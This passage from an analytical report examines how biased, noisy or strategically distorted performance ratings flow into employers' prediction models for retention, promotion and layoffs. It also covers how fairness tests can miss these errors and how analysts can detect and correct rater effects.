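where $r_g$ is the reliability of ratings in the employee's group. The shift $G$ drops out completely. But a lower reliability pulls the estimates closer to the average, so fewer people in that group can reach a high cutoff.

If two groups work equally well and the analyst has corrected the shift perfectly, differences in reliability can still affect who is admitted. With reliability of .65 in one group and .45 in the other, a cutoff on these estimates that admitted 20% of the first group would admit 15.6% of the second. A cutoff below the average would instead admit a larger share of the group with noisier ratings. It is not obvious which groups have noisier ratings at work. In the meta-analysis described earlier, supervisors' ratings followed measured work more closely for Black employees than for white ones.

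### Biased ratings, sound outcome

In practice, the analyst does not know how large the group shift is. The model may be able to estimate it from the outcome if the outcome is free of the same bias.

Suppose again that two groups perform equally well and that supervisors rate the second group $d_R = 0.3$ lower. The outcome rises one for one with performance, except that some bias may lower it by $d_Y$ for the second group. All of these are in standard deviations of the ratings within a group. In a linear model with two features, the rating and group membership, the weight on belonging to the second group is

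$$r\,d_R - d_Y$$

If the outcome is next year's work, measured by a reliable count of correctly settled claims, $d_Y$ is zero and the weight is $0.65 \times 0.3 = +0.195$. People in the second group do better than their ratings suggest, so the model raises their predictions until the two groups' average predictions are equal. Without group membership or a stand-in for it, the second group's average prediction would be about 0.19 lower than the first group's. If the groups are the same size, the second group's average would be about 0.1 too low and the first group's about 0.1 too high. Imperfect stand-ins correct only part of this error.

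This is why removing group membership from a model can make it less fair. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) make the same point about race. The point is mathematical, and the law may still forbid an employer to use group membership in this way.

Although quitting is the employee's decision, it can still reflect errors in ratings, because people whose supervisors underrate them may leave as a result. A model's prediction of more resignations among these employees would then be accurate, and its errors would not show that unfair ratings were the cause.

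Performance after promotion has another problem, because the firm can observe it only for the people it promoted. If managers hold women to a higher standard, the women they promote will tend to have unrecorded strengths that the promoted men lack. A model trained on promoted employees will then predict more success for a woman than for a man with the same file. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they prove that whether it occurs depends on the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict.

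| Label | Employees in the training data | Predictions for women as managers' bias against them grows |
|---|---|---|
| Performance after promotion | Only those promoted | More favourable |
| Promoted or not | Everyone | Less favourable |
| Promoted and successful, with everyone else counted as a failure | Everyone | Less favourable |

The same patterns appeared in a simulation based on more than 350,000 searches by New York police. As the simulated police became more biased against Black pedestrians, a model trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer Black people in the half it rated riskier, while a model trained on the decision to search put more there.

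A reversal does not make the predictions accurate. The performance of the women the firm promoted does not show how the women it passed over would have performed, just as the few promoted claims handlers with low ratings did not show how the other 90 would have performed. The result also depends on an unbiased measure of performance after promotion, and most firms would use another rating.

### When the outcome shares the bias

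Suppose the outcome is instead a promotion committee's score, and the committee underrates the second group by 0.3, as the supervisors do. The weight on group membership becomes $0.195 - 0.3 = -0.105$, so the model lowers the second group's predictions further than their low ratings already do. Even with the same features and no mistake by the analyst, including group membership now adds to the bias instead of removing it.

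The American retailer may be an example, because it promoted women less often than men with the same ratings. A model of its past promotions that used gender as an input would lower women's predicted chances of promotion beyond the effect of their lower potential ratings, whatever the reason for the difference in promotion rates.

Such a model would appear accurate when tested. Suppose that 65% of the variance in ratings comes from performance, 25% from the supervisor's lasting opinion of the employee and 10% from chance. Scores from an independent judge with equally noisy opinions would correlate .65 with the ratings. If the same supervisor scores the employee's readiness for promotion, his opinion affects both scores and the correlation could reach .90. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* makes the general point that measurement error can inflate or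 weaken a correlation, depending on the kind of error. An analyst who chose between the two models by their accuracy would pick the one that had learned the supervisor's opinions.

Calibration, another common check, fails in the same way. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of promotion are promoted. If a firm unfairly promotes only 10% of a group of women, a model that gives each of them a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated for that group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which a predictor stayed calibrated against the biased label for one group at every level of bias tested.

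### The rating as the label

Errors in ratings affect a model most directly when the rating is itself the outcome, as when an employer predicts who will get a top rating next year. If the ratings are biased by gender, leaving gender out of the features may not help much, because other features can be correlated with it.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much of a group shift in scores passes into a model's predictions. They treated as correct the scores, from 4 to 20, that admissions officers had given 1,112 applicants to a master's programme. They then created biased scores by adding an average of $b$ points to men's scores and subtracting the same average from women's. They trained models to predict the biased scores from the text of the applications, without gender as a feature.

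To measure the bias, they rewrote each application to look like a man's and like a woman's, and compared the two predictions:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias of a model trained on the correct scores} + 2b \times \text{change in the apparent chance that the applicant is male}$$

The last term, which measures how much the features reveal about gender, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, so nearly all of the shift passed through the model. The first term was −0.64, a rather uncertain estimate that slightly favours women. With $b = 1$, the same application would therefore score about 1.2 points higher if it were a man's rather than a woman's. When Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, a model still predicted gender with an AUC of 81%.

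They also simulated admitting the top 20%. As $b$ rose to 2.5, the share of women fell almost to zero. The average correct score of those admitted also fell, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women. The bias is artificial, so the experiment shows how a shift spreads, but not how large it is in any workplace.

Accuracy was misleading here as well. Models that used the full text predicted the biased scores better than a model that used only 396 features that admissions officers considered relevant, but the latter predicted the correct scores better.

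Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain how an extra feature can worsen a model's predictions. Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a substitute for crime. Of two people with equal arrest records, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the area therefore improves predictions of arrest but can worsen predictions of crime. Their rule is to leave out a feature if, given the other features, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the other way round.

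A supervisor's leniency can have the same effect. Suppose that 65% of the variance in ratings comes from performance, 15% from leniency and 20% from chance, and that everyone keeps the same supervisor and performs as well next year as this year. Of two employees rated 4, the one with the lenient supervisor probably did worse work but will probably get the higher rating next year. The table shows the average squared error as a share of the variance in ratings.

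| Features | Error against next year's rating | Error against true performance |
|---|---|---|
| This year's rating | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| This year's rating and the supervisor's leniency | 0.35 | 0.30 |

An analyst can calculate only the errors in the first column, and these are lower for the worse model. Random noise in the label would not cause this. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that if the label differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra information generally improves predictions of both the label and the outcome.

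### Fairness tests on biased labels

A fairness test, which compares a model's results between groups, can miss such problems when it relies on the same ratings. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews from employees' CVs, uses it to sift job applicants, and checks standard fairness measures on data it had set aside. The company wants to know how good employees are, but its tests compare the predictions with reviews. If supervisors underrate some group, the tests treat the low reviews as correct.

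The earlier cutoff example shows how a model can pass on errors in ratings. The two groups each have 1,000 employees, including 200 top performers. Supervisors rate the second group 0.3 standard deviations too low, with no noise, so they give top ratings to 200 people in the first group and 127 in the second. A model that predicts these ratings perfectly would repeat the error, predicting top ratings for only 127 of the second group's 200 top performers.

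| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True top performers | 200 | 200 |
| Employees with a top rating | 200 | 127 |
| Employees the model selects | 200 | 127 |
| Share of top-rated employees it selects | 100% | 100% |
| Share of those selected who have a top rating | 100% | 100% |
| Share of true top performers it selects | 100% | 64% |

The model passes a test of equal recall, because it finds the same share of top-rated people in each group, and a test of predictive parity, because its selections are correct equally often in each group. However, it has missed 73 of the second group's best people, and neither test can detect this because the labels for those 73 are also wrong.

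A test for demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would reveal the difference between 20% and 12.7%. The test doesn't use the label, so errors in the label can't hide the gap. But it can't show whether the gap is fair, because the rates would still be 20% and 12.7% if the second group really had only 127 top performers.

A useless model can also pass a test that compares selection rates, since a model that assigned scores at random would have equal rates on average. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms for screening CVs and found that several of those that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

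Biased labels can even make a worsening model seem to improve. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this in software that outlines objects in pictures. When the researchers increased the corruption of the labels from 50% to 75% in a set of face photographs, the gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones.

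Since an employer rarely has the correct labels, Fawkes and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis. The analyst assumes that at most a certain share of labels, say 5%, is wrong, then calculates the best and worst values of the fairness measure that are consistent with the data. If the worst value is unacceptable, passing the fairness test is weak evidence that the model is fair. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova had already developed such an analysis for models that predict reoffending, and found that even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on the conclusions about fairness.

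Fawkes and colleagues extended the method and applied it to 14 datasets common in fairness research. On average, demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. On one census dataset, 5% wrong labels combined with 5% of people missing from the data were enough to make the worst case as bad as the measure allows. These results assume that the errors fall exactly where they do the most damage, so they don't show that a typical test is that far off. Assumptions about how the errors arise can narrow the range considerably, but wrong assumptions may give false confidence.

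Random mistakes spread evenly over both groups would do less harm than mistakes concentrated in one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, much as supervisors did to the 73 top performers. The relabelling harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did.

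The best check is a dataset with both biased labels and actual outcomes. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one with 856 records of school pupils. The biased labels are people's predictions of how well each pupil would do, and the outcomes are the pupils' actual results. They trained models on the human predictions, applied a range of methods for making the models fairer, and compared the models' predictions with both sets of labels.

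The fairer models were less accurate when measured against the human predictions, which is the trade-off researchers usually report, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The ranking of methods changed too, and those with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the actual results. This makes sense because a method that removes bias has to make predictions that differ from biased labels, and the usual test counts each difference as an error. These findings come from one small dataset, and the school results probably contain some bias of their own. But an employer that picks a fairness method by its accuracy against past ratings could well pick the wrong one.

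### Why a strategic shift is harder to remove

If ratings for everyone in a group are too high or too low by the same amount, the error is a single number for that group, and a well-measured outcome is enough to estimate it. When raters distort ratings strategically, the error varies between raters and between employees rated by the same person.

Suppose that supervisors add 0.3 standard deviations to half of all ratings and subtract 0.3 from the other half, for unrecorded reasons. The average shift is zero, so subtracting it corrects nothing. In the mildest case, where the shifts are unrelated to performance and to the outcome, they act as extra noise and lower the reliability of the ratings from .65 to .60.

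More often a strategic shift will be related to the outcome. If supervisors raise the scores of people they expect to lose, the correlation between rating and quitting becomes

$$\operatorname{corr}(R,Y) = \frac{\sigma_T\,\operatorname{corr}(T,Y) + \sigma_S\,\operatorname{corr}(S,Y)}{\sigma_R}$$

With everything measured in standard deviations of the ratings before the shift, $\sigma_T = .81$. Performance correlates −.20 with quitting, as before. The shift has a standard deviation of .3, correlates +.3 with quitting and is unrelated to performance. The observed correlation between ratings and quitting weakens from −.16 to −.07. If the shift had a standard deviation of .6, the correlation would be slightly positive, and the model would predict that better-rated people quit more.

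The usual correction for noise would not fix this. Dividing by the square root of .65 moves the correlation only from −.07 to about −.08, far from the true −.20, because the formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the outcome. The shift does contain information, since it reflects what supervisors know about who might leave. But the rating adds the shift to performance, which is related to leaving in the opposite direction, so the two partly cancel out.

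A shift in ratings can also depend on something that matters for the work. At the Chinese professional service firm, the effect of qualifying for promotion on an employee's average rating depended on the share of her raters who were peers. To undo the effect, an analyst would need to know that share for every employee, and to separate better work from favouritism in non-peers' ratings, which show only the two combined.

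Dropping the feature behind the shift does not solve the problem if the feature is also a legitimate predictor. Isley and colleagues tested this by giving extra points to applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering. Their model with only relevant features showed no gender bias when they changed the applicant's apparent gender, but the quality of the people it admitted fell as the extra points increased. An applicant's subject was one of the relevant features, so the model could learn the unjustified reward along with the subject's real predictive value. The same could happen with project experience at Ruth's insurer. If supervisors inflate the ratings of people with project experience because they want them promoted, a model trained on those ratings will give that experience too much weight, but a model without it would leave out experience that may help a team leader.

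## What employers do with the predictions, and how that changes later ratings

An unfair prediction harms an employee only when the employer acts on it. Companies publish little about how they use such predictions, and the public cases are uneven.

| Decision | Employer | Performance rating | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention plans | Sabre, about 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Retention raises | IBM, since 2012 | Unclear, but meant for high performers | Yes |
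| Pay advice | IBM | Performance data of some kind | Yes, including forecast demand for skills |
| Promotion | American retail chain, 2011–15 | Yes, with a potential rating | None reported |
| Succession plans and training places | No documented case of a model | | |
| Layoffs | US federal agencies, since September 2026 | Yes | No |
| Layoffs | Meta, 2026 | Alleged | Alleged, and Meta denies it |

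### Retention offers and pay

At Sabre, a travel technology company, "regrettable attrition" (the loss of people it wanted to keep) rose from 5% to 9% between July 2017 and March 2018, according to its software supplier, Visier. IoT ONE, which publishes business case studies, reports that Sabre combined its five-point performance ratings with each employee's predicted risk of leaving and found nearly 220 top performers whose predicted risk was above 15%.

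Sabre gave these people career discussions, pay reviews and more time with their managers, and regrettable attrition fell to 7.5%. The rate had just risen sharply, so some of that fall might have happened anyway, and neither account mentions a comparison group that would show how much. Sabre also concluded from exit interviews that managers' attention did more than money to keep people, but these interviews are an odd basis for that conclusion because they reach only the people who left.

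IBM has run a programme called Proactive Retention since 2012. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Case Study of IBM's Use of Cognitive People Analytics* describes a model that uses 11 factors to predict departures. The programme compares an employee's risk of leaving and the cost of a raise with the cost of losing that person, and recommends a raise where it seems worthwhile. It is unclear whether ratings are among the 11 factors.

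The case study puts the net benefit to IBM at more than $250 million. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how many people would have left without the raise. In 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said the company could predict with 95% accuracy who would leave in the next six months (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). As explained earlier, an accuracy figure like this means little when few people quit.

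A second IBM tool, CogniPay, advises managers on raises. SHRM reports that the tool uses data on performance, what other employers pay for similar jobs, demand for the employee's skills, and how often people with those skills quit. IBM estimates that attrition fell by 50% because managers acted on the advice. But managers choose whose raises to approve, and the people they choose may have been more likely to stay anyway.

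### Promotion, succession and training

Firms have said much less about using models for promotion. The American retailer and the professional service firms described earlier used ratings directly, and there is no report of a model being used to choose the candidates.

The closest IBM comes to recommending promotions to managers is Blue Matching, which instead sends employees a weekly list of internal vacancies that suit their location, pay grade, role and experience. SHRM reports that about 50,000 people had enrolled and 1,500 had moved to new jobs.

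Some managers consult chatbots about personnel decisions. In a 2025 ResumeBuilder.com poll of managers, reported by Allwork.Space (2025), 78% said they had consulted one about raises, 77% about promotions and 66% about whom to lay off. A 2026 HiBob poll, covered in The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026), found that AI informed 50% of decisions on raises. Neither poll deserves much weight. "Consulting" a chatbot could mean asking it to rank a team by rating or asking how to word a letter.

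No employer seems to have documented using a model to decide who joins a succession plan or gets a training place. Employers may well use models for those decisions too in the future.

### Layoffs

US federal agencies now choose whom to lay off mainly by rating, without any predictive model. Previously they looked at tenure and length of service first, according to FedManager's *Trump Administration Moves to Prioritize Performance in Federal Layoffs*. Under the rules that took effect on 2 September 2026, a rating of 5 earns an employee 7 points, a 4 earns 5, a 3 earns 3, and anything lower earns nothing. The agency adds up the points for the last three ratings, adds 3 or 5 points for eligible veterans, and normally releases the people with the lowest totals first. Tenure and length of service only break ties. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, gives an example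 in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026):

| Employee | Last three ratings | Points from ratings | Veterans' points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera | 5, 5, 4 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Singh | 5, 4, 3 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Morgan | 5, 4, 3 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Taylor | 4, 4, 3 | 13 | 5 | 18 |

Rivera is the safest of the four. If one supervisor had given Rivera a 4 instead of a 5 in one of those years, the total would have been 17, and Rivera would have been the first to lose their job. A change of supervisor alone can move a rating by one level, as it did at the Scandinavian service firm.

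Critics wanted to keep the old order. A comment on the proposal, published by Democracy Forward, argues that Congress required objective layoff procedures to restrain favouritism and pretext. Length of service has a clear advantage here because a supervisor can't change it. But it is weak evidence of who does good work, and the government defends the new rules as a way to keep the better performers.

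In February 2025, Meta laid off employees it called "low performers", though no one has reported that it used a model to select them. Fortune (2025) quoted former employees who rejected the label. One wrote that the company had never given them corrective feedback or put them on an improvement plan. The magazine could not establish what Meta counted as a low performer.

Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce, and 26 of those selected sued in 2026. They allege that Meta chose people with the help of AI systems, records of keystrokes and AI use, and "algorithmically assisted performance ranking and calibration", in the words of the complaint quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff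 picks hit workers*).

All 26 had taken protected leave, and they say the scores counted their absence as poor performance. Someone who completes ten tasks a month and is away for four months of the year finishes 80 tasks instead of 120. A score that averages those tasks over twelve months could show output falling by a third, though the person worked as fast as before. The federal rules avoid one version of this problem by giving an employee with only two ratings the average of their points for the missing year, instead of a zero.

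The judge refused to stop the layoffs while the dispute continued, mainly because damages or back pay could later compensate for most of the losses. But he found "serious questions" about the merits and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four plaintiffs who held work visas, as Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports. The ruling did not determine how much the ratings or any model influenced the selections.

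### One rating used twice

Before making a retention offer, an employer has to estimate who might leave and decide who is worth paying to keep. *Is It Worth It To Win The Talent War* makes the point that turnover can help or hurt an employer, depending on who goes. A low rating usually raises the predicted risk that an employee will quit, but also makes the employer less willing to pay to prevent it.

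Ribes, Touahri and Perthame (2017), in *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design*, describe an employer in this position. Retention spending, they write, usually takes account of performance, potential and the risk of leaving. Their model of that risk, built for about 1,000 people in one type of job, also included performance and potential ratings among its candidate features, and low performance ratings turned out to be important for predicting who would quit. (They disguised the figures for confidentiality, in a way meant to preserve the conclusions.)

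Suppose Ruth Adler's employer, an insurer, makes a retention offer to anyone with a rating of at least 4.0 and a predicted risk of quitting of at least 15%. Her colleague Tom got a 4.4 last year. This year his supervisor has scored four of the five dimensions but is undecided about cooperation. The table applies the invented model from Ruth's example to three possible scores.

| | Cooperation: 3 | Cooperation: 4 | Cooperation: 5 |
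|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Change since last year | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Rank within team | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Predicted risk of quitting | 21% | 16% | 13% |
| Retention offer | No, rating too low | Yes | No, risk too low |

If the supervisor gives Tom a 3 instead of a 4, the model predicts a higher risk that he will leave, but he loses the offer. He would also lose it with a 5. The insurer's ratings have a reliability of .65 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the error in one rating has a standard deviation of $0.4 \times \sqrt{0.35}$, or 0.24 points. That is more than the 0.2 points between adjacent columns, so whether Tom gets an offer is largely luck.

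Ratings may matter less for the risk estimate at some firms. McKinsey Quarterly reports that the top predictors of unwanted departures among the consultancy's own staff were a lack of mentoring and of affiliation with like-minded colleagues, not ratings and pay as the firm had expected. At such a firm, a low rating would barely raise an employee's estimated risk of leaving, but it could still disqualify them from a retention offer.

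### How acting on a prediction changes the next year's data

An employer that acts on a score treats the employee differently. That can change how well she works and whether she stays, and her record then becomes training data for the next version of the model.

Retention offers can make a correct prediction that someone is likely to quit look wrong. Suppose 100 highly rated and 100 low-rated employees at the insurer each have a 30% chance of quitting within a year without a retention offer. An offer halves that chance, but the insurer makes offers only to highly rated employees whose predicted risk is at least 20%. Each year the analyst retrains the model on the previous year's records, and the insurer replaces employees who leave with similar people.

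| Year | Predicted risk for the highly rated | Offers made | Highly rated who quit | Low-rated who quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 15 | 30 |

In the first year, the model predicts 30 departures among highly rated employees, and only 15 happen. An analyst who checks the forecast will think it was twice as high as it should have been, although it was right about what would have happened without the offers. The retrained model then predicts that highly rated employees are likely to stay, so the insurer stops making offers and the departures return. Training on several years of data would dampen the swings, but the model would still average the risk of leaving with an offer and the risk without one. Recording who got an offer would help, but the offers could still look as if they drove people away, as at the Italian financial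 company.

Other decisions can make an unfair rating self-fulfilling. Suppose two claims handlers are equally good, but one gets a higher rating by luck. That handler gets the training place, learns something and does better the next year, which makes the lucky rating look like a good forecast.

The same can happen to a whole group. In the earlier example, the insurer admitted 20% of one group to leadership training, but only 12.7% of a group that performed equally well but whose ratings were 0.3 standard deviations too low. If the training improves a person's performance by half a standard deviation, the first group's average rises by 0.10 standard deviations and the second's by 0.06, which creates a gap of almost 0.04 between them.

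The gap is small, though it could grow if the insurer repeats the exercise every year. It is also a real difference in performance, so anyone who compared the ratings with output would conclude that this part of the difference in ratings was deserved.

The steps an employer takes to reduce turnover can also change later ratings. Ribes and colleagues tested retention policies by altering employees' records and rerunning their model. When they simulated moving managers to new teams before they had spent two years in position, the predicted share of leavers fell from 41.5% to 32.3%. This method treats a correlation in old records as cause and effect. The 41.5% also looks too high, since only about 20% of these employees actually left each year. Rebalancing the training data may explain the excess. If the employer did rotate its managers, many employees would get a new rater every other year.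 Their scores would rise or fall with the new manager's rating habits, and the model would treat those shifts as changes in the employees.

Few studies follow a real employer's model through several rounds of retraining. The arithmetic shows that these loops can arise, but their strength in practice is mostly unknown.

### When managers know what a rating triggers

If Tom's supervisor knew the insurer's rules and wanted to keep Tom, he would have a reason to give him exactly 4.0, whatever he thought of Tom's cooperation. Supervisors already tend to rate more generously when administrative decisions depend on the score, so using ratings for a new purpose may well change them.

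This is a problem for a model trained before the programme began. Back then, a 4.0 was a supervisor's opinion of someone's work. Now some employees are rated 4.0 because their supervisors fear losing them, and they are more likely to quit than employees with that rating used to be. Testing the model on old records wouldn't reveal this, because supervisors had no offer to win when they gave those ratings.

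Federal supervisors face a larger version of the same temptation, because they know that a 5 instead of a 4 is worth two points in a future layoff. A separate rule lets agencies limit the share of employees who get the top two ratings, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*. Such a limit can keep a kind supervisor from protecting everybody with 5s, so protecting one employee can leave another more exposed to a layoff.

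Ratings could also fall for reasons unrelated to work. In Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workers Get Tougher Reviews, Fewer Job Protections*, Jacqueline Simon, the policy director of a union for federal employees, predicted that people who defy the president's appointees risk being fired, with performance as the stated reason. Simon opposes the rules, which took effect only in September 2026, too recently to show how supervisors will respond.

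### AI in the review itself

In a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, but the difference may only reflect who answered and how the question was worded.

A manager who uses software to turn three hasty notes into two polished paragraphs adds no knowledge of the employee. The polished text may even be worse than the notes for an analyst who extracts features from written reviews. Careful and careless managers could produce text that looks equally thorough, and the software's phrases could look like the manager's observations.

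Language models might also describe women and men differently, or make everyone's review sound alike. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that test either possibility in performance reviews are hard to find. Researchers could test for bias by changing only the name on a manager's notes, as earlier experimenters did with CVs.

A well-documented system that proposes the rating itself is just as hard to find. The Meta plaintiffs' unproven claim that algorithms helped with ranking and calibration comes closest.

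Employers have been more open about rating staff on their use of AI. Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that managers at the cybersecurity company Mimecast now take AI into account in reviews, and that AI agents send them regular reports on each employee's AI use. A Mimecast vice president told her that the company rewards the value people create, not how much they use the tools. But he also said that employees who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend towards a rating below "meeting expectations". The plaintiffs in the Meta case say that the reviews behind the layoffs depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI (Carrier Management, 2026).

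AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, commissioned by the software company monday.com, in which 87% had already changed how they evaluate staff. Of those, 75% rewarded how often someone uses AI, and 63% gave more weight to critical thinking. Employees can easily inflate a count of AI use by running pointless requests, and including the count changes what the rating measures. If the insurer started counting AI use in 2026, Ruth's rise from 3.4 to 3.6 might mean only that she had opened a chatbot more often, but the model would still lower her predicted risk of quitting.

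AI use can also count against an employee. Samuel Meyers and colleagues ran experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but without judging the quality of the work. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI* that employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. Tangermann writes that this hurts employees' chances of promotion, which is plausible, but his figures measure only trust. If the effect carries over to reviews, using AI could raise one employee's rating and lower another's, depending on whether the supervisor follows company policy or personal instinct.

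### How employees react to algorithmic decisions

Employees mostly dislike having algorithms make decisions about them. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples totalling 24,578 people. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower perceived fairness and trust, and made the organisation less attractive to work for. The strength of these reactions depended on how much of the decision the algorithm made. Many of these results concern job applicants, who may not react as employees do.

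Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, found that involving AI in promotion decisions strengthened people's intention to quit, and traced this to a feeling that the organisation was treating them as less than human. CUHK Business School reports that participants also felt less committed and more inclined to retaliate. Choi suggests that people doubt that AI can understand personal circumstances, and feel powerless when they can't follow how it reached its conclusion.

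The school also says that, in practice, such employees are more likely to look for another job. But the participants reported only intentions, and many people who say they want to leave never do. If even a few of them do leave, an employer that introduces a promotion model will raise its own turnover, and a quit model trained on earlier years will underestimate how many people are about to leave.

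## Detecting and correcting distorted ratings, and what the law requires

An employer can check ratings for distortion before using them in a model. The checks require details that personnel systems often discard: who gave each rating, what the score was before the calibration meeting, and when an employee changed supervisor. The checks rarely prove that one person's score is wrong, but they can identify managers, departments or groups whose ratings an analyst shouldn't accept without further scrutiny.

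### Checks on the ratings

The analyst starts with each manager's average and spread, because these need only one year of scores. At Ruth Adler's insurer, ratings average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Even if every manager rated alike, the averages of nine-person teams would differ by chance, with a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{9}$, or 0.13. About 95% would fall between 3.34 and 3.86. The insurer has roughly 440 such teams, so about 20 would fall outside that range by chance. A high average is therefore weak evidence against any one manager.

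A narrow spread is better evidence. If ratings follow a bell curve, fewer than one in a thousand nine-person teams would have a standard deviation of 0.1 or less by chance. A manager who gives ratings that close together is probably not distinguishing between people.

Next the analyst measures agreement between raters, using employees who work for two supervisors. Both supervisors should submit their scores before discussing them. A precise estimate requires more employees than most firms expect. With 100 employees and an observed correlation of .60, the 95% confidence interval runs from .46 to .71, which is too wide to tell mediocre ratings from good ones. With 1,000 employees, it runs from .56 to .64.

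With several years of records, the analyst can estimate each supervisor's effect on ratings from employees who change supervisor, as Frederiksen and colleagues did at the Scandinavian service firm. The method can compare only supervisors linked by such moves. If nobody moves between claims and sales, the analyst can't tell whether high ratings in sales reflect generous supervisors or good staff.

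Small numbers are a problem here too. The error in one of the insurer's ratings has a standard deviation of 0.24. That standard deviation can rise to about 0.34 for the change between two ratings, and is about 0.20 for the average change of three people. A supervisor whose three new staff gained an average of 0.2 points may therefore not be generous. The analyst should also check that ratings weren't already rising before the move, and that people who move the other way lose about as much as the others gain.

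Comparing ratings with objective measures helps to separate lenient rating from good management. If teams under high-rating supervisors also settle more claims correctly, leniency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Benchmarks other than performance can also be useful. Huang and colleagues used promotion requirements, such as tenure and project experience, to see whether different raters responded to the same fact in the same way.

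An employer with ratings from colleagues can run the same peer-competition regression. It should add a baseline for each rater, which the original regression lacked. The test requires records of who rated whom. At the Chinese firm, the ratings were anonymous to colleagues, but the archive identified each rater. An employer that has promised anonymity could have an outsider run the test with codes in place of names.

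Strategic rating by supervisors may be visible in the scores around a cutoff. The insurer's scores move in steps of 0.2, and its retention programme requires a 4.0 for an offer. If the number of 4.0s jumps after the programme starts while the number of 3.8s falls, supervisors are probably adjusting scores to win offers. The analyst has to compare the scores with those from the years before the programme, because supervisors may always have favoured round numbers.

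The analyst should measure gaps between groups after these checks, because differences between supervisors can create them. With 2,000 people in each of two groups, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.03, so even a small gap can be detected. With 40 in each, it is 0.22, and a gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. The analyst should calculate the gap across the whole firm and again within each job and grade. The second figure compares people doing similar work, but it can hide bias if unfair ratings in the past kept one group in lower grades. Gaps in performance and potential ratings should be calculated separately, because the gender gaps in the two ran in opposite directions at the American retailer.

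Finally, the analyst fits the prediction model with and without the ratings and compares the results on later records. If 50 of 1,000 test employees quit, an AUC of 75% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The difference between two models can be estimated more precisely when both are tested on the same people, but a gain of one point could still be chance. The comparison is less useful for promotions, because the ratings help to decide them.

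### Correcting for the rater

The simplest correction is to replace each score with the employee's rank in the team. Huang and colleagues used ranks within departments partly because these don't change when raters become more lenient from one year to the next. But when ranks in a team of nine are scaled from 0 to 1, employees in adjacent places are 0.125 apart even if their scores are almost identical. If a supervisor gives everyone a 4, the scores can't be used to rank the team.

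Subtracting each supervisor's estimated effect keeps the distances between the scores that supervisor gave. But this effect combines leniency, $l$, with $m$, whatever good management adds to the team's real performance.

Suppose a supervisor's staff are rated 0.4 points higher than they would be elsewhere, half because of leniency and half because of good management. Subtracting all 0.4 points makes every team member's rating 0.2 points too low, which is half a standard deviation. If 20% of them deserved a training place under a common cutoff, only about 9% would get one, because the correction also removed the effect of good management.

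If leniency and management skill are unrelated, the best correction subtracts only part of the effect:

$$\text{share to subtract} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(l)}{\operatorname{Var}(l)+\operatorname{Var}(m)}$$

An analyst can estimate that share only with a measure of team performance that doesn't come from supervisors. Evidence that some supervisors give higher ratings partly because they manage better shows that the share is below one, but an analyst can't use it to calculate the share at other firms.

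The right correction also depends on the decision. A bonus rewards work already done, so an employee who did better because of a good manager should keep the credit. A promotion usually takes her away from that manager, so it makes sense to ask how she would do without the help. In a model that predicts resignations, the analyst can enter the average score the supervisor gives and the employee's score relative to the team as two separate features, and estimate from the data how much each one matters.

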